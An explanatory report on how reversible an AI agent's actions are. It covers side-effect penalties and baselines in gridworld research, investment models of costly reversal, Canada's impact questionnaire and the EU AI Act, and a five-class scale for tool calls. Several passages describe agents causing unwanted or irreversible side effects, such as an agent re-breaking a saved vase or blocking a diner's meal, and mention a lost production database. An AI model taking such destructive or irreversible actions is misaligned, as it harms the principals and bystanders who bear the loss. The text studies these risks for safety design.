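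The score depends heavily on what counts as a step. A recovery that takes ten days has a reachability of 0.90 if each step is a day, but only 0.09 if each step is an hour. Someone applying the measure to a company's agent would have to choose γ to suit the business, and that choice could easily affect the result more than anything measured afterwards.

R also combines delay and the risk of failure in one number. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of getting back in ten steps and otherwise never gets back. R is 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, about the same as if the agent were certain to get back in 79 steps. A principal would probably want to know which case it faced, because a backup copy helps with a risk of failure and waiting longer does not.

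### From reachability to a penalty

A simple penalty for irreversible actions is 1 − R, where R is the reachability of some earlier state. Krakovna and colleagues found that this works badly because the penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible. An agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking more.

Their Box environment shows the problem in a milder form. A box blocks the agent's route to a goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. But doing so leaves the agent on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent takes the shorter one.

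This is the strict standard of restoration, and it leads to a silly result here because nobody cares which side of the box the agent is on. Krakovna and colleagues also define a variant of reachability that gives partial credit for reaching a similar state. This variant is closer to compensation, and both require somebody to decide what counts as similar enough.

Their main remedy is *relative reachability*, which counts all the states that the agent's action has made harder to reach:

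**penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)**

The *baseline* is a state to compare with the current one, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. For each state s, the formula counts how much less reachable s is from the current state than from the baseline, and ignores any gain.

The paper works through an example with two vases and four possible states, in which the agent has broken vase 1 when it could have done nothing. The table uses γ = 1, so each state is either reachable or not.

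| State | Reachable from the baseline? | Reachable after breaking vase 1? | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both vases intact | Yes | No | 1 |
| Only vase 1 broken | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Only vase 2 broken | Yes | No | 1 |
| Both vases broken | Yes | Yes | 0 |

The penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. If the agent breaks both vases, it can no longer reach any other state, and the penalty rises to 0.75. With γ at 0.99, the penalty for breaking vase 1 is 0.4975, slightly lower because "only vase 2 broken" was already one step away before the break.

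The agent's total reward is its reward for the task minus β times this penalty, where β is a constant the designer chooses. A suitable β lets the agent break eggs to make an omelette, since the task is worth much more than the eggs, but stops it from knocking over a vase to save a few steps.

The formula gives every state equal weight, which is hard to defend outside a gridworld. A temporary file with a thousand possible versions would count for more than a contract that is either signed or unsigned. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, but those weights would require judgements about what matters, which a general formula might have avoided.

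### Choosing a baseline

The penalty depends on the baseline as much as on the formula. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The *starting state* is the state when the agent began. The *inaction* baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had never acted. The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its latest action.

They tried each baseline in the Box environment and in two others with conveyor belts. In Sushi, a belt carries a dish to a hungry diner, and the agent only has to reach a goal square. In Vase, a belt carries a vase towards a drop, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability.

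| Environment | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the diner's sushi off the belt | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone |
| Vase | Saves the vase | Saves the vase, then puts it back to break | Saves the vase |
| Box | Pushes the box to the side | Pushes the box to the side | Pushes the box to the side |

If the baseline is the starting state, the diner eating the meal counts as an irreversible change, so the agent prevents it. The equivalent in business software would be an agent that stops a customer from cancelling an order because the order existed when the agent started work.

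The inaction baseline fixes this, because the diner would have eaten the sushi anyway. But in Vase, the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent collects its 50 points and then returns the vase to the belt to avoid further penalties.

Discounting causes this last failure. With γ at 1, taking the vase off the belt incurs no penalty, since the agent can put it back, and the agent has nothing to gain by breaking it. With γ at 0.99, even an easily reversed action carries a small penalty at every step until the agent undoes it. A graded measure therefore requires more care about the baseline than one meant only to forbid irreversible actions.

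Stepwise inaction passed all three tests because it penalises each action only once, but it can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt and the vase breaks later, the baseline already includes the broken vase by then, so the designer has to add a forecast of what each action will lead to. The agent also lacks an incentive to offset unwanted delayed effects that it has already set in motion, as Flo points out in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter. For example, an agent that had paid the wrong supplier would, at its next step, be compared with a world in which the money had already gone, so the penalty would give it no reason to ask for a refund.

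Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, which will crash if the driver does nothing. An agent that spills coffee in the car gets no penalty, because the spill makes no difference compared with a crash. Payroll software has the same problem, since staff go unpaid if the agent does nothing. Slides from a talk by Krakovna, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list how to define inaction outside toy environments as an open question.

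The exact calculation is also hard to scale because it requires the reachability of every state from every other. A program with 20 on/off settings has about a million states and a trillion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues accept that the exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a sample of representative states.

Later researchers kept the idea of preserving options but moved away from counting states. Attainable utility, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2019, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn a range of other rewards. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, proposes giving the agent extra reward for remaining able to complete tasks it might face later. This seems closer to what a principal cares about than the number of states the agent can still reach. A business, for example,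 wants to keep its customer records because it will need them for later work.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Krakovna and colleagues gave their agents a perfect model of what would happen if the agents did nothing. However, Google's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that agents usually lack a model good enough to work out how easily they can reverse an action. The post presents a method from Grinsztajn and colleagues' *There Is No Turning Back* (2021) that needs only records of what happened.

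An action's reversibility within K steps is the highest probability, over all policies, of returning to the earlier state in at most K steps. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves boxes around a warehouse, a particular push takes at least 17 moves to undo. That push counts as fully reversible if K is 20 and irreversible if K is 10. Discounted reachability multiplies the score by γ for each step of the return, so a 17-step return would score 0.84 with γ at 0.99.

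This probability is hard to calculate directly, so Grinsztajn and colleagues train a neural network on an easier task. They show it two states from the same run, in random order and no more than a set number of steps apart, and the network predicts which came first. Broken vases always come after intact ones, so the network soon gets such pairs right every time. If it does no better than chance on a pair, the agent must go from each state to the other about equally often, and the change is probably reversible. Nobody has to label any actions, because the order of the states is already recorded in the run.

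Designers can use the result to reduce the agent's reward for moves that seem hard to reverse, or to filter out any action whose estimated reversibility falls below a threshold. In simple tasks, Grinsztajn and colleagues trained agents that never failed and had no side effects, even without access to the task's reward.

However, the estimate depends on how the agent behaved in the recordings. If nobody in a company's records ever asked for a refund, payments would always run in one direction and look irreversible, even if every supplier would have returned the money. Conversely, if the network is given only an account's balance, and payments from new customers often bring that balance back to an earlier figure, a mistaken payment could look reversible although the money never came back.

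Later work revisited both the learned estimate and the threshold. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to recognise states the agent can't get out of, so that the agent can ask a person for help when it reaches one. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the fixed time window, which hides actions that take a long time to reverse, and the use of one threshold for every situation. It instead updates an estimate of reversibility as the agent acts, and adds a rollback that returns the agent to an earlier state.

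Most of this research concerns agents in games and simulated robots, and it is now mainly of historical interest for agents that use software. The graded score has lasted better than the methods for calculating it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) credits this line of work, including Grinsztajn and colleagues, with establishing that reversibility is a matter of degree, and its system scores tool calls from 0 to 1.

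### Buying at one price and selling at another

An agent in a gridworld only has to take more steps to go back. A firm that regrets buying a machine can often sell it the same week, but for less than it paid. In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility*, Abel and Eberly (1996) study a firm that buys capital, such as machines or buildings, at one price and sells it at a lower one, without knowing how profitable the capital will be in future.

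Suppose a machine costs $100 and sells for $70, and a firm expects it to earn $85 over its remaining life. A firm without the machine shouldn't buy one, because $85 is less than $100. A firm that already owns one shouldn't sell it, because $85 is more than $70. Both firms are right to do nothing, even though they have the same prospects and only one has a machine.

Abel and Eberly's solution has the same form. They calculate two thresholds for the revenue that one more unit of capital would bring in. The firm buys capital when this revenue is above the upper threshold, sells when it is below the lower one, and does neither in between. Each threshold is a "user cost", meaning the cost of having a unit of capital for a period. The upper one applies to capital the firm might buy, and the lower one to capital it might sell.

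In the limiting case of full reversibility, the purchase and resale prices are equal, so the thresholds meet and the range of inaction disappears. Davis and Cairns (2015), in *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"*, show that the decision is then simple. With interest at 5% a year and wear at 10%, a $100 machine costs $15 a year to own. The firm should have the machine in any year when it brings in more than $15 and get rid of it when it brings in less. Uncertainty about later years doesn't matter, since the firm can always get its money back. In the opposite case, full irreversibility, the resale price is zero. A firm with no running costs then never sells, and it waits for much better prospects before it buys.

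Economic models suggest that even a 5% resale loss can make a purchase a much harder decision than one with no loss. An earlier abstract of *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* reports that even when the gap between the purchase and resale prices is small, the user costs are closer to those under complete irreversibility than to those under free reversal. Davis and Cairns reach a similar conclusion with a different model. This is probably because a firm that could trade for free would adjust its machines after every small change in the market, and small losses on that many trades soon add up. Cancellation fees would add up in much the same way for an agent that books and cancels hundreds of times a day.

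The gap also varies by asset and over time. Baley and Blanco (2025), in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility*, estimate it at 12% for Chilean manufacturers, so equipment bought for $100 would resell for $88. They inferred this from how firms invest rather than from second-hand prices. The causes they mention include equipment that suits only one user, buyers who suspect a hidden fault, and dealers' fees. For comparison, the $99 fee on a $300 flight is a gap of 33%.

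The average gap between purchase and resale prices can understate the loss from going back, because the relevant resale price is the one available when the principal would want to sell. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995) points out that a steel company wants to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, which is when other steel companies don't want to buy one. Its office furniture is easier to sell, because firms in other industries can use it. An agent that books 50 hotel rooms for a conference could face the same problem. If one guest drops out, the company can probably pass the room on to someone else. If the organisers cancel the conference, everyone who booked for it is trying to get rid of rooms in the same city on the same day.

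### Act now or wait

A firm that is unsure about a purchase can often wait and learn more. How much it should give up by waiting depends on the cost of reversing the purchase. The following example is a small version of the two-period model that Abel and colleagues use.

An asset costs 100 today. Next month it will turn out to be worth either 150 or 40, with equal chance, and the owner will be able to resell it for 70. A buyer who waits until then will know the value and can still buy the asset for 100.

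Buying now earns 50 in the good case. In the bad case, the owner sells for 70 rather than keep something worth 40, and loses 30. The expected profit is 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 30 = 10. A buyer who waits earns the same 50 in the good case and doesn't buy in the bad case, so the expected profit is 0.5 × 50 = 25.

Waiting is therefore better by 15, the expected reversal loss (a 50% chance of losing 30). Buying now is better only if having the asset a month early earns more than 15, for example in rent.

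| Resale price | What the owner does in the bad case | Loss in the bad case | Expected profit from buying now | Expected profit from waiting | Early earnings needed to justify buying now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Sells | 0 | 25 | 25 | More than 0 |
| 70 | Sells | 30 | 10 | 25 | More than 15 |
| 0 | Keeps it, at 40 | 60 | −5 | 25 | More than 30 |

In the middle row, buying now has a positive expected profit, so a firm that asks only whether a purchase should make money would go ahead, giving up 15 by not waiting. Holding an agent's action at an approval gate is also a way of waiting, so the same comparison applies.

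The bottom row would be the same for any resale price up to 40. An owner can always keep the asset, so the loss never exceeds the price minus what the asset is still worth to them. This is easy to forget when an agent makes the mistake. If an agent orders blue chairs when the office wanted grey, and the shop charges 60% of the price to take them back, it may be better to keep them.

In this simple example, the required early earnings rise in proportion to the resale loss. At a resale price of 95, they would be only 2.5. The finding that small losses matter a great deal comes from models where a firm repeatedly buys and sells as conditions change, so it may not apply to an agent's one-off purchase.

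A guaranteed resale price also makes the worst outcomes less important. Suppose the asset might fall to 10 instead of 40. With resale at 70, the calculation doesn't change, because the owner would sell either way. With no resale, the loss in the bad case rises from 60 to 90, and the early earnings needed rise from 30 to 45. Abel and colleagues call the general result a "Goldilocks principle", meaning that news matters to the decision only if it is neither so good that the firm would buy more nor so bad that it would sell. A right to a refund at a known price is useful to an agent's principal partly because the principal doesn't have to guess how bad a mistake could get.

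Abel and colleagues stress, though, that waiting is worthwhile because the buyer can still buy later, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify it. If the price next month will be 120, waiting is worth only 0.5 × 30 = 15, and with resale at 70, early earnings of more than 5 justify buying at once. If today is the only chance to buy, waiting is worth nothing, and the purchase is worthwhile even without early earnings. An agent that finds a cheap flight may be in this position, because the fare could be gone before anyone answers its request for approval.

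### Prices without delay, delay without prices

Discounted reachability counts the time an agent needs to reach a state but, as Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge, not any reward it loses on the way. If the states didn't include the passenger's money, cancelling a flight would score 0.99 whether the fee was $99 or nothing, because it takes one step. If they did include it, the state with the full $300 might be unreachable, and losing one dollar would count the same as losing all of it.

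The measure also treats a step of delay as equally bad in every case. A company archive and a car rental firm's bookings would get the same score if each took two days to restore, although nobody may need the archive that week. For this reason, the expected-loss formula separates the time to restore, T, from the harm per day, h.

Abel and Eberly's model has the opposite gap. It includes the price of going back but no delay, since it assumes that the firm can sell as soon as it wants to. By that measure, Railway's restore of the PocketOS database would look nearly free, because it took half an hour of work and the weekend without bookings would not count.

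Later economic models include time. Dixit and Pindyck (1997), in *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, let the resale price fall as equipment becomes obsolete. In one of their calculations, a unit of capital costs 3 and sells for 1. With fixed prices, the firm buys when its index of demand reaches 6.58 and sells only if demand drops to 0.098. If the resale price falls at 20% a year, the firm sells much sooner, at 0.246, because waiting lowers the price it can get. A principal with a shrinking refund should likewise be quicker to cancel a doubtful booking. But the firm in this model still receives its money as soon as it decides to sell. Dixit and Pindyck mention, as a possible extension, equipment so specialised that the firm has to wait for one of a few potential buyers.

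Neither measure accounts for someone who would rather let a mistake stand, so neither fits Citibank's dispute with Revlon's lenders. Discounted reachability takes the maximum over the agent's own policies and treats everyone else as part of the environment. The investment model assumes that the firm can always sell at the going price to a buyer who wants the deal.

Both measures can include the chance that the other party refuses. If the recipient of a payment agrees to return it four times in five, and the return takes ten steps, reachability is 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. If the buyer offering 70 for the asset backs out one time in five, leaving the owner with something worth 40, the expected reversal loss rises from 15 to 18. Neither measure supplies the 0.8 chance of agreement used in both examples.

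## Government scales: Canada's impact questionnaire and the EU AI Act

Officials deciding whether software may refuse someone a work permit must judge how reversible a refusal would be without a grid of states to count or a resale price to look up. Canada's federal government has its departments complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, where reversibility accounts for a few of the many points. The European Union's AI Act also makes ease of correction a factor when the European Commission considers new high-risk uses of AI, but it doesn't allow certain harms to be treated as easy to reverse.

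### Canada's four levels

The questionnaire supports the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in April 2019. The directive covers software that makes or helps make government decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as who gets a benefit or who may enter the country. A department must complete the questionnaire and publish the results before it puts a system into use. The answers place the system in one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter rules.

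The directive's 2023 text described the levels by the size of the impact and by what decisions at each level would "often" lead to:

| Level | Size of impact | Reversibility and duration |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to none | Reversible and brief |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term |
| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual |

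In May 2024, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page still described the levels as "distinguished based on criteria of reversibility and expected duration". The current version, dated October 2025, defines them by size of impact and adds that they "also vary" with duration, reversibility, and the system's context and data.

The change therefore came between May 2024 and October 2025, around the time of the directive's fourth review. In its slides for that review, *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Secretariat explained that it was rewriting the directive's level descriptions to "more accurately reflect the assessment areas" in the questionnaire. This doesn't suggest that officials had come to think reversibility less important, and the Secretariat's accompanying draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024),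 kept it in every level, from "easily reversible" impacts at Level I to irreversible ones at Level IV.

The old sentence was also misleading when it was in force, because the same page set the level by a percentage score and reversibility was only one part of that score. The revision mostly made the description match how the level was calculated.

### From answers to a level

The current questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points.

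| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the Secretariat sets the points for each question by judging its significance relative to the others. The weights are therefore a policy choice, and a score of 60% does not necessarily mean twice the harm of 30%.

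The score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. The table also includes the rules on human involvement and approval from the directive's 2023 text.

| Level | Score | Who may make the decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | The system alone | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | The system alone | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | A person must make the final decision | The department's deputy head |
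| IV | 76–100% | A person must make the final decision | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At Levels III and IV, people must also be able to intervene at specific points in the process. The 2024 draft kept this division but added that people check the quality of Level I and II systems and can override their decisions. It also proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve those systems. The four levels therefore have only two rules on whether software may decide alone, with the boundary at about half the maximum score.

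A department can lower its score by managing the risks well. Another 41 questions, worth up to 75 points, cover matters such as consultation, data quality, appeals and privacy. If a department earns at least 60 of those points (80%), it deducts 15% from its risk score.

Suppose a system has a raw score of 90. That is 53% of the maximum, so the system is at Level III and a person must make the final decision. The deduction lowers the score to 76.5, or 45%, which moves the system to Level II, where it may decide alone. A department with 59 mitigation points would get no deduction. If percentages round to the nearest whole number, the deduction moves every raw score from 86 to 100 down from Level III to Level II.

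Some of the mitigation measures make a wrong decision easier to undo. An appeals process lets people challenge it, and a good log shows what the system did. Consulting another department doesn't help undo a decision, but its points count equally towards the 60.

### The questions on reversibility and duration

The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains both questions: "Are the impacts resulting from the decision reversible?" and "How long could impacts from the decision last?" The table lists the four answers to each question from mildest to most serious, with the durations slightly shortened.

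| Reversibility | Duration |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Most likely brief |
| Likely reversible | Some last months, and some may linger |
| Difficult to reverse | Can last years |
| Irreversible | Mostly perpetual |

An earlier version of the questionnaire asked how long impacts "will" last. "Could" is better because it prompts officials to consider the bad cases as well as the usual one.

Neither question covers the cost of a reversal, who has to agree to it or how long the affected person has to request it. "Likely reversible" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the department will probably be able to undo all the harm, or that it can certainly undo most of it.

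The Secretariat's page gives the maximum points for each area but not for each answer. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, a completed form, shows that an older version gave 1 point each to the mildest answers on reversibility ("Reversible") and duration.

Suppose each worse answer adds one point, so both questions run from 1 to 4. Changing both answers from mildest to most serious then adds 6 points, or 3.6% of the maximum. A level is about 42 points wide, so these answers could change a system's level only if its score were already close to a boundary. Even if each step added three points, the two questions together could move the score by only 18 points, or 11%, which is less than half a level. By comparison, the mitigation deduction in the example above was worth 13.5 points.

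Under the one-point assumption, a decision with irreversible and perpetual impacts would get 8 points from these two questions. It would probably get more for its effects on rights, health or income, but it would need about 86 in total before a person had to make the final decision. Because Level IV is described as irreversible and perpetual, officials could easily assume that an irreversible decision is automatically Level IV, but most of the points have to come from other questions.

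### A benefits model at Level I

The Employment and Social Development form concerns a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits. New information about a claim can mean that the department has paid too much or too little, and about 300,000 claims a year need to be reviewed. The model predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the cases where it expects no change and give officers more time for the rest.

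The system's raw score was 30. Questions about data supplied 18 of those points, including 4 for connecting to other computer systems, while questions about reversibility and duration supplied 2. The older questionnaire had a maximum of 126 points, so the system scored 24%, which put it at Level I. Three more points would have taken it to 26% and Level II. At the time, Level II added requirements such as an outside expert's review and a public notice, but it did not require a human to make the decision.

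Employment and Social Development Canada's answer of "Reversible" seems right about the payment but doubtful about the whole mistake. In the worst case it describes, a person is owed a higher benefit but the model marks their claim as needing no change. An officer can correct the amount later and pay what is owed, but somebody has to notice the mistake first, and an underpaid claimant may not know to ask. The department planned random spot checks and said that officers would recalculate any claim whose owner made an inquiry. If neither catches a mistake, it could last indefinitely.

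The form also asks departments to explain their answers on reversibility and duration. This department wrote about reducing its backlog, in the same words it used for several other questions, and didn't address how a claimant would get the money back or how long that would take.

### When nobody knows the answer

If a department doesn't know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells it to select the option with the lowest score, which for reversibility is "Reversible".

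This can change who makes the decision. Take again the system with a raw score of 90 and no mitigation deduction, and suppose that score includes the most serious answers on reversibility and duration. If the team has investigated both, the system scores 53% and is at Level III. If the team has investigated neither, it enters the lowest answers, which under the one-point assumption reduces the raw score to 84. That is just under 50%, so the same system is at Level II and may decide alone. A department that wants to avoid Level III therefore has a reason not to investigate.

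The rule can fairly be defended at an early stage, because departments first complete the questionnaire when they begin designing a system and many answers are still unknown. Assuming the worst for every unknown answer would push harmless projects into the higher levels. Departments must complete the questionnaire again before launch and may have to supply evidence for their answers. They must also publish the final results, so outsiders can object to a convenient guess.

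Outsiders can object more easily if they can see which answers are guesses. For some questions, including whether the training data is representative, the 2025 text lets officials choose "Unsure" and explain why. The reversibility question doesn't offer that option. An official could admit uncertainty in the explanation, but the recorded answer would still be "Reversible". Waghmare and Sufi's scale for tool calls takes the opposite approach to unknown tools.

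### Harms the EU never counts as easily reversible

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for AI systems with certain high-risk uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets essential public benefits. Article 7 allows the European Commission to add uses to the high-risk list within the areas it already covers. A new use must pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as the uses already listed.

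Article 7(2)(i) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed with the technical means available. An outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights cannot count as "easily corrigible or reversible", even if it looks simple to correct.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which revises the Act, leaves the rule in Article 7 unchanged but postpones the start of the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

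Canada gave its benefits model one point because the model's impacts were reversible. Under the EU's approach, though, underpaying a claimant could not count as easily reversible if it harmed a fundamental right, even if an officer could correct the payment in a minute.

The best argument for the EU's bar is that correcting a record often leaves much of the harm in place. Suppose a department wrongly stops someone's housing benefit and restores it two months later with full back payment. Reversing the decision costs the department little, but the claimant may have lost their home in the meantime. In the expected-loss formula, most of the loss is interval harm and residue, and it falls on the claimant rather than the organisation assessing the system. Without the bar, a developer could point to a restore button or an appeals form as evidence that its product was low-risk.

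The same 2026 revision contains an even clearer case, a ban on AI systems for making realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The European Union cites "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" among its reasons. Deleting such an image may stop it from spreading further, but it does not undo the harm to a victim whose colleagues have already seen it.

The main objection is that the bar applies however small the harm. Suppose recruitment software unfairly rejects an applicant at each of two employers. One employer notices within an hour and reinstates the application, while the other notices after filling the job. If both mistakes harm a fundamental right, neither counts as easily reversible, although the first applicant may have lost nothing. A developer that builds a fast appeals process therefore gets less credit than it probably deserves.

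The bar also means that ease of reversal under point (i) can hardly ever count in favour of leaving a use off the list. The Commission can add a use only if it threatens health, safety or fundamental rights, and the bar covers nearly every outcome that matters to that decision. One could reasonably read the bar as excluding only the word "easily", so that the Commission may still treat a correction that takes a month as better than none. But that reading gives the Commission no way to distinguish a month from an hour if both corrections are complete.

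The bar seems better suited to Article 7 than to an agent's individual actions. The Commission classifies a whole type of use in advance, without knowing how well each organisation will handle mistakes, and it has good reason to doubt promises that they will be easy to fix. An agent's principal can know much more about a particular action. If a clinic's agent moves an appointment to the wrong day and moves it back before the patient or any staff see the change, it would make no sense to call the mistake hard to reverse. If the patient has already missed treatment, restoring the calendar entry does not undo that. For individual actions, it would make more sense to bar a mistake from counting as easily reversible only when it is likely to harm someone's health, safety or rights before anyone can correct it.

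## Reversibility Classes: a five-level scale for tool calls

Reversibility Classes, a scale that Waghmare and Sufi published in November 2026, applies to single tool calls. Someone first records what each tool does and how a user could undo it. A program then uses these records to put each call into one of five classes before the call runs. Canada's questionnaire and the EU AI Act apply to whole systems or types of use, so an agent can't use either to decide whether it may move one appointment without asking.

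| Class | Name | When it applies | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1 | Restorable | The principal can restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
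| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort, or the call changes access, credentials, availability or something physical | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | The call discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

A call with several effects belongs in the class of its least reversible effect. If an agent edits a private file and announces the edit on a public website, the call is R4, because nobody can make readers forget the announcement. A person can still authorise an R4 call.

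If the principal accepts flight credit, the Delta ticket would probably be R2, since the principal knows the $99 fee in advance. A booking that costs exactly $50,000 to cancel could also be R2, because a limited cost can still be large, so the principal has to choose the budget carefully. Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge that a compensable action can still do serious harm, and they don't offer the scale as a replacement for judging severity.

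The software's approval gate is simpler than the table. By default, it requests a person's approval for every R2, R3 and R4 call, and keeps the user's existing permission settings for R0 and R1.

### Restorable calls, unknown calls and backups

An R1 call must meet all three conditions for restoration described earlier: a full record of the old state, a principal who can write it back alone, and no outsiders affected. For example, an audit log might contain a customer's old address, but if only an administrator can edit the customer's record, an employee's agent can't treat overwriting the address as R1.

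The condition about outsiders exists because undoing an action doesn't undo what other people did in response. In *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) give the example of an agent that withdraws an offer to a supplier after the supplier has acted on it. They conclude that the only general protection is to control who can see an effect before it is final.

This condition would exclude much office work if it were applied strictly, because so much software notifies people when something changes. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put deliberate delivery to outsiders in R4 but disregard incidental notifications. Moving a meeting could presumably still be R1 even if the calendar automatically emails the people invited. Waghmare and Sufi accept that the boundary needs clearer guidance.

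If the program doesn't recognise a tool, it puts the call in R4. Canada's rule does the opposite and gives unknown answers the lowest score. The agent must then ask before every call until somebody records what the tool does, so the agent's owner has a reason to find out.

Many tools can do both harmless and harmful things, so the program also looks at the details of the call. It starts from the class of the tool's broadest effect and lowers it only if the call matches a specific safer form. A database command that begins with SELECT usually just reads data, but it can also run a function that changes data, so the program doesn't lower the class based on that word alone. Waghmare and Sufi ran 738 checks of these rules and got the expected class every time. But they derived the expected classes from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows the rules, not that the rules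 are right.

A backup can lower a call's class to R1. The owner must specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep the copy. Before the call runs, the program must receive confirmation that the copy exists. If the backup fails, the call returns to its original class. In a test of four files where no backup was available, the program treated each edit as R4 and withheld it.

A backup lowers an action's class only for what it can restore. Copying a file doesn't make a payment reversible, and no backup can lower the class of a disclosure. Somebody also has to check that the copy is complete, because the program only confirms that it exists. PocketOS, for example, had a backup that was three months old.

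### The registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi applied the scale to 536 tools from 20 servers, which are programs that make tools available to agents. These include tools for editing files, querying databases and controlling a browser.

| Class | Number of tools | Share of the registry |
|---|---|---|
| R0 (no effect) | 333 | 62% |
| R1 (restorable) | 31 | 6% |
| R2 (compensable) | 18 | 3% |
| R3 (hard to recover) | 39 | 7% |
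| R4 (irreversible) | 115 | 21% |

More than half of the tools that change anything are R4. This share measures something different from Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible, because the registry counts each tool once, however rarely agents use it, and classes it by the broadest thing it can do. Anthropic counted calls, and an agent might read a hundred files for every message it sends. The registry's labels are also drafts, which Waghmare and Sufi wrote and audited with help from AI.

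### Why the standard hints can't express compensation

The servers in the registry use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP already lets a server describe each tool with four yes-or-no hints. The meanings and defaults below come from MCP's *Class ToolAnnotations*.

| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool changes nothing | No |
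| Destructive | It may do more than add things | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
| Open-world | It can interact with outside entities, such as websites | Yes |

In a March post, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes these defaults as deliberately cautious. It also warns that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, so users shouldn't rely on hints from servers they don't trust.

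Waghmare and Sufi used trusted hints to assign each tool a class. Read-only tools are R0, and any other open-world tools are R4. The remaining tools are R3 if they are destructive and R1 if they aren't.

No combination of hints produces R2, because no hint covers what it would take to make up for an action. Suppose one tool books flights that the customer can cancel for $99, and another books nonrefundable flights. Both change something and deal with an outside airline, so both become R4. No hint lets a server state the fee, the deadline or who has to agree. Trofimov and Novikov independently reached the same conclusion when they compared the hints with what software needs to recover from failed tasks.

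They also describe a case where knowing how to compensate isn't enough. A payment tool stops responding, and the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. Requesting a refund would be a mistake if the payment never happened. The agent needs a way to check what happened to the original payment, which the hints don't provide either. Reversibility Classes don't cover this case, because each class describes a call that succeeds as requested.

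Waghmare and Sufi could compare hints with registry labels for 481 of the 536 tools, and the two differed for 118. The hints put 85 tools in a less reversible class than the labels did, and 33 in a more reversible one. Using the hints instead of the labels would make their gate require approval for 41 more tools and stop requiring it for 20.

Most of the agreement was about tools that change nothing. The hints matched the registry for 280 of 303 R0 tools but only 83 of the other 178. They put 32 of the 39 R3 tools in R4, and 11 of the 13 R2 tools there too. An owner who relied on hints alone would therefore know fairly well which tools only read, but would have little idea how hard it is to undo what the others do. (The registry may be wrong in some of these cases, so the 118 differences are not all errors in the hints.)

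Many tools have no hints. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, tried to start 400 randomly chosen MCP servers. On the 195 that started, 58.8% of the 2,766 tools had no hints, compared with 41.5% in a hand-picked set. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools that agents could reach over the internet. Only 12.9% had a meaningful "destructive" hint, since the hint doesn't apply to read-only tools.

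The hints haven't changed since. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the standard's July revision, lists no new ones. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, a group that includes people from GitHub, OpenAI and Microsoft is considering whether the four hints are adequate, but it can only make recommendations.

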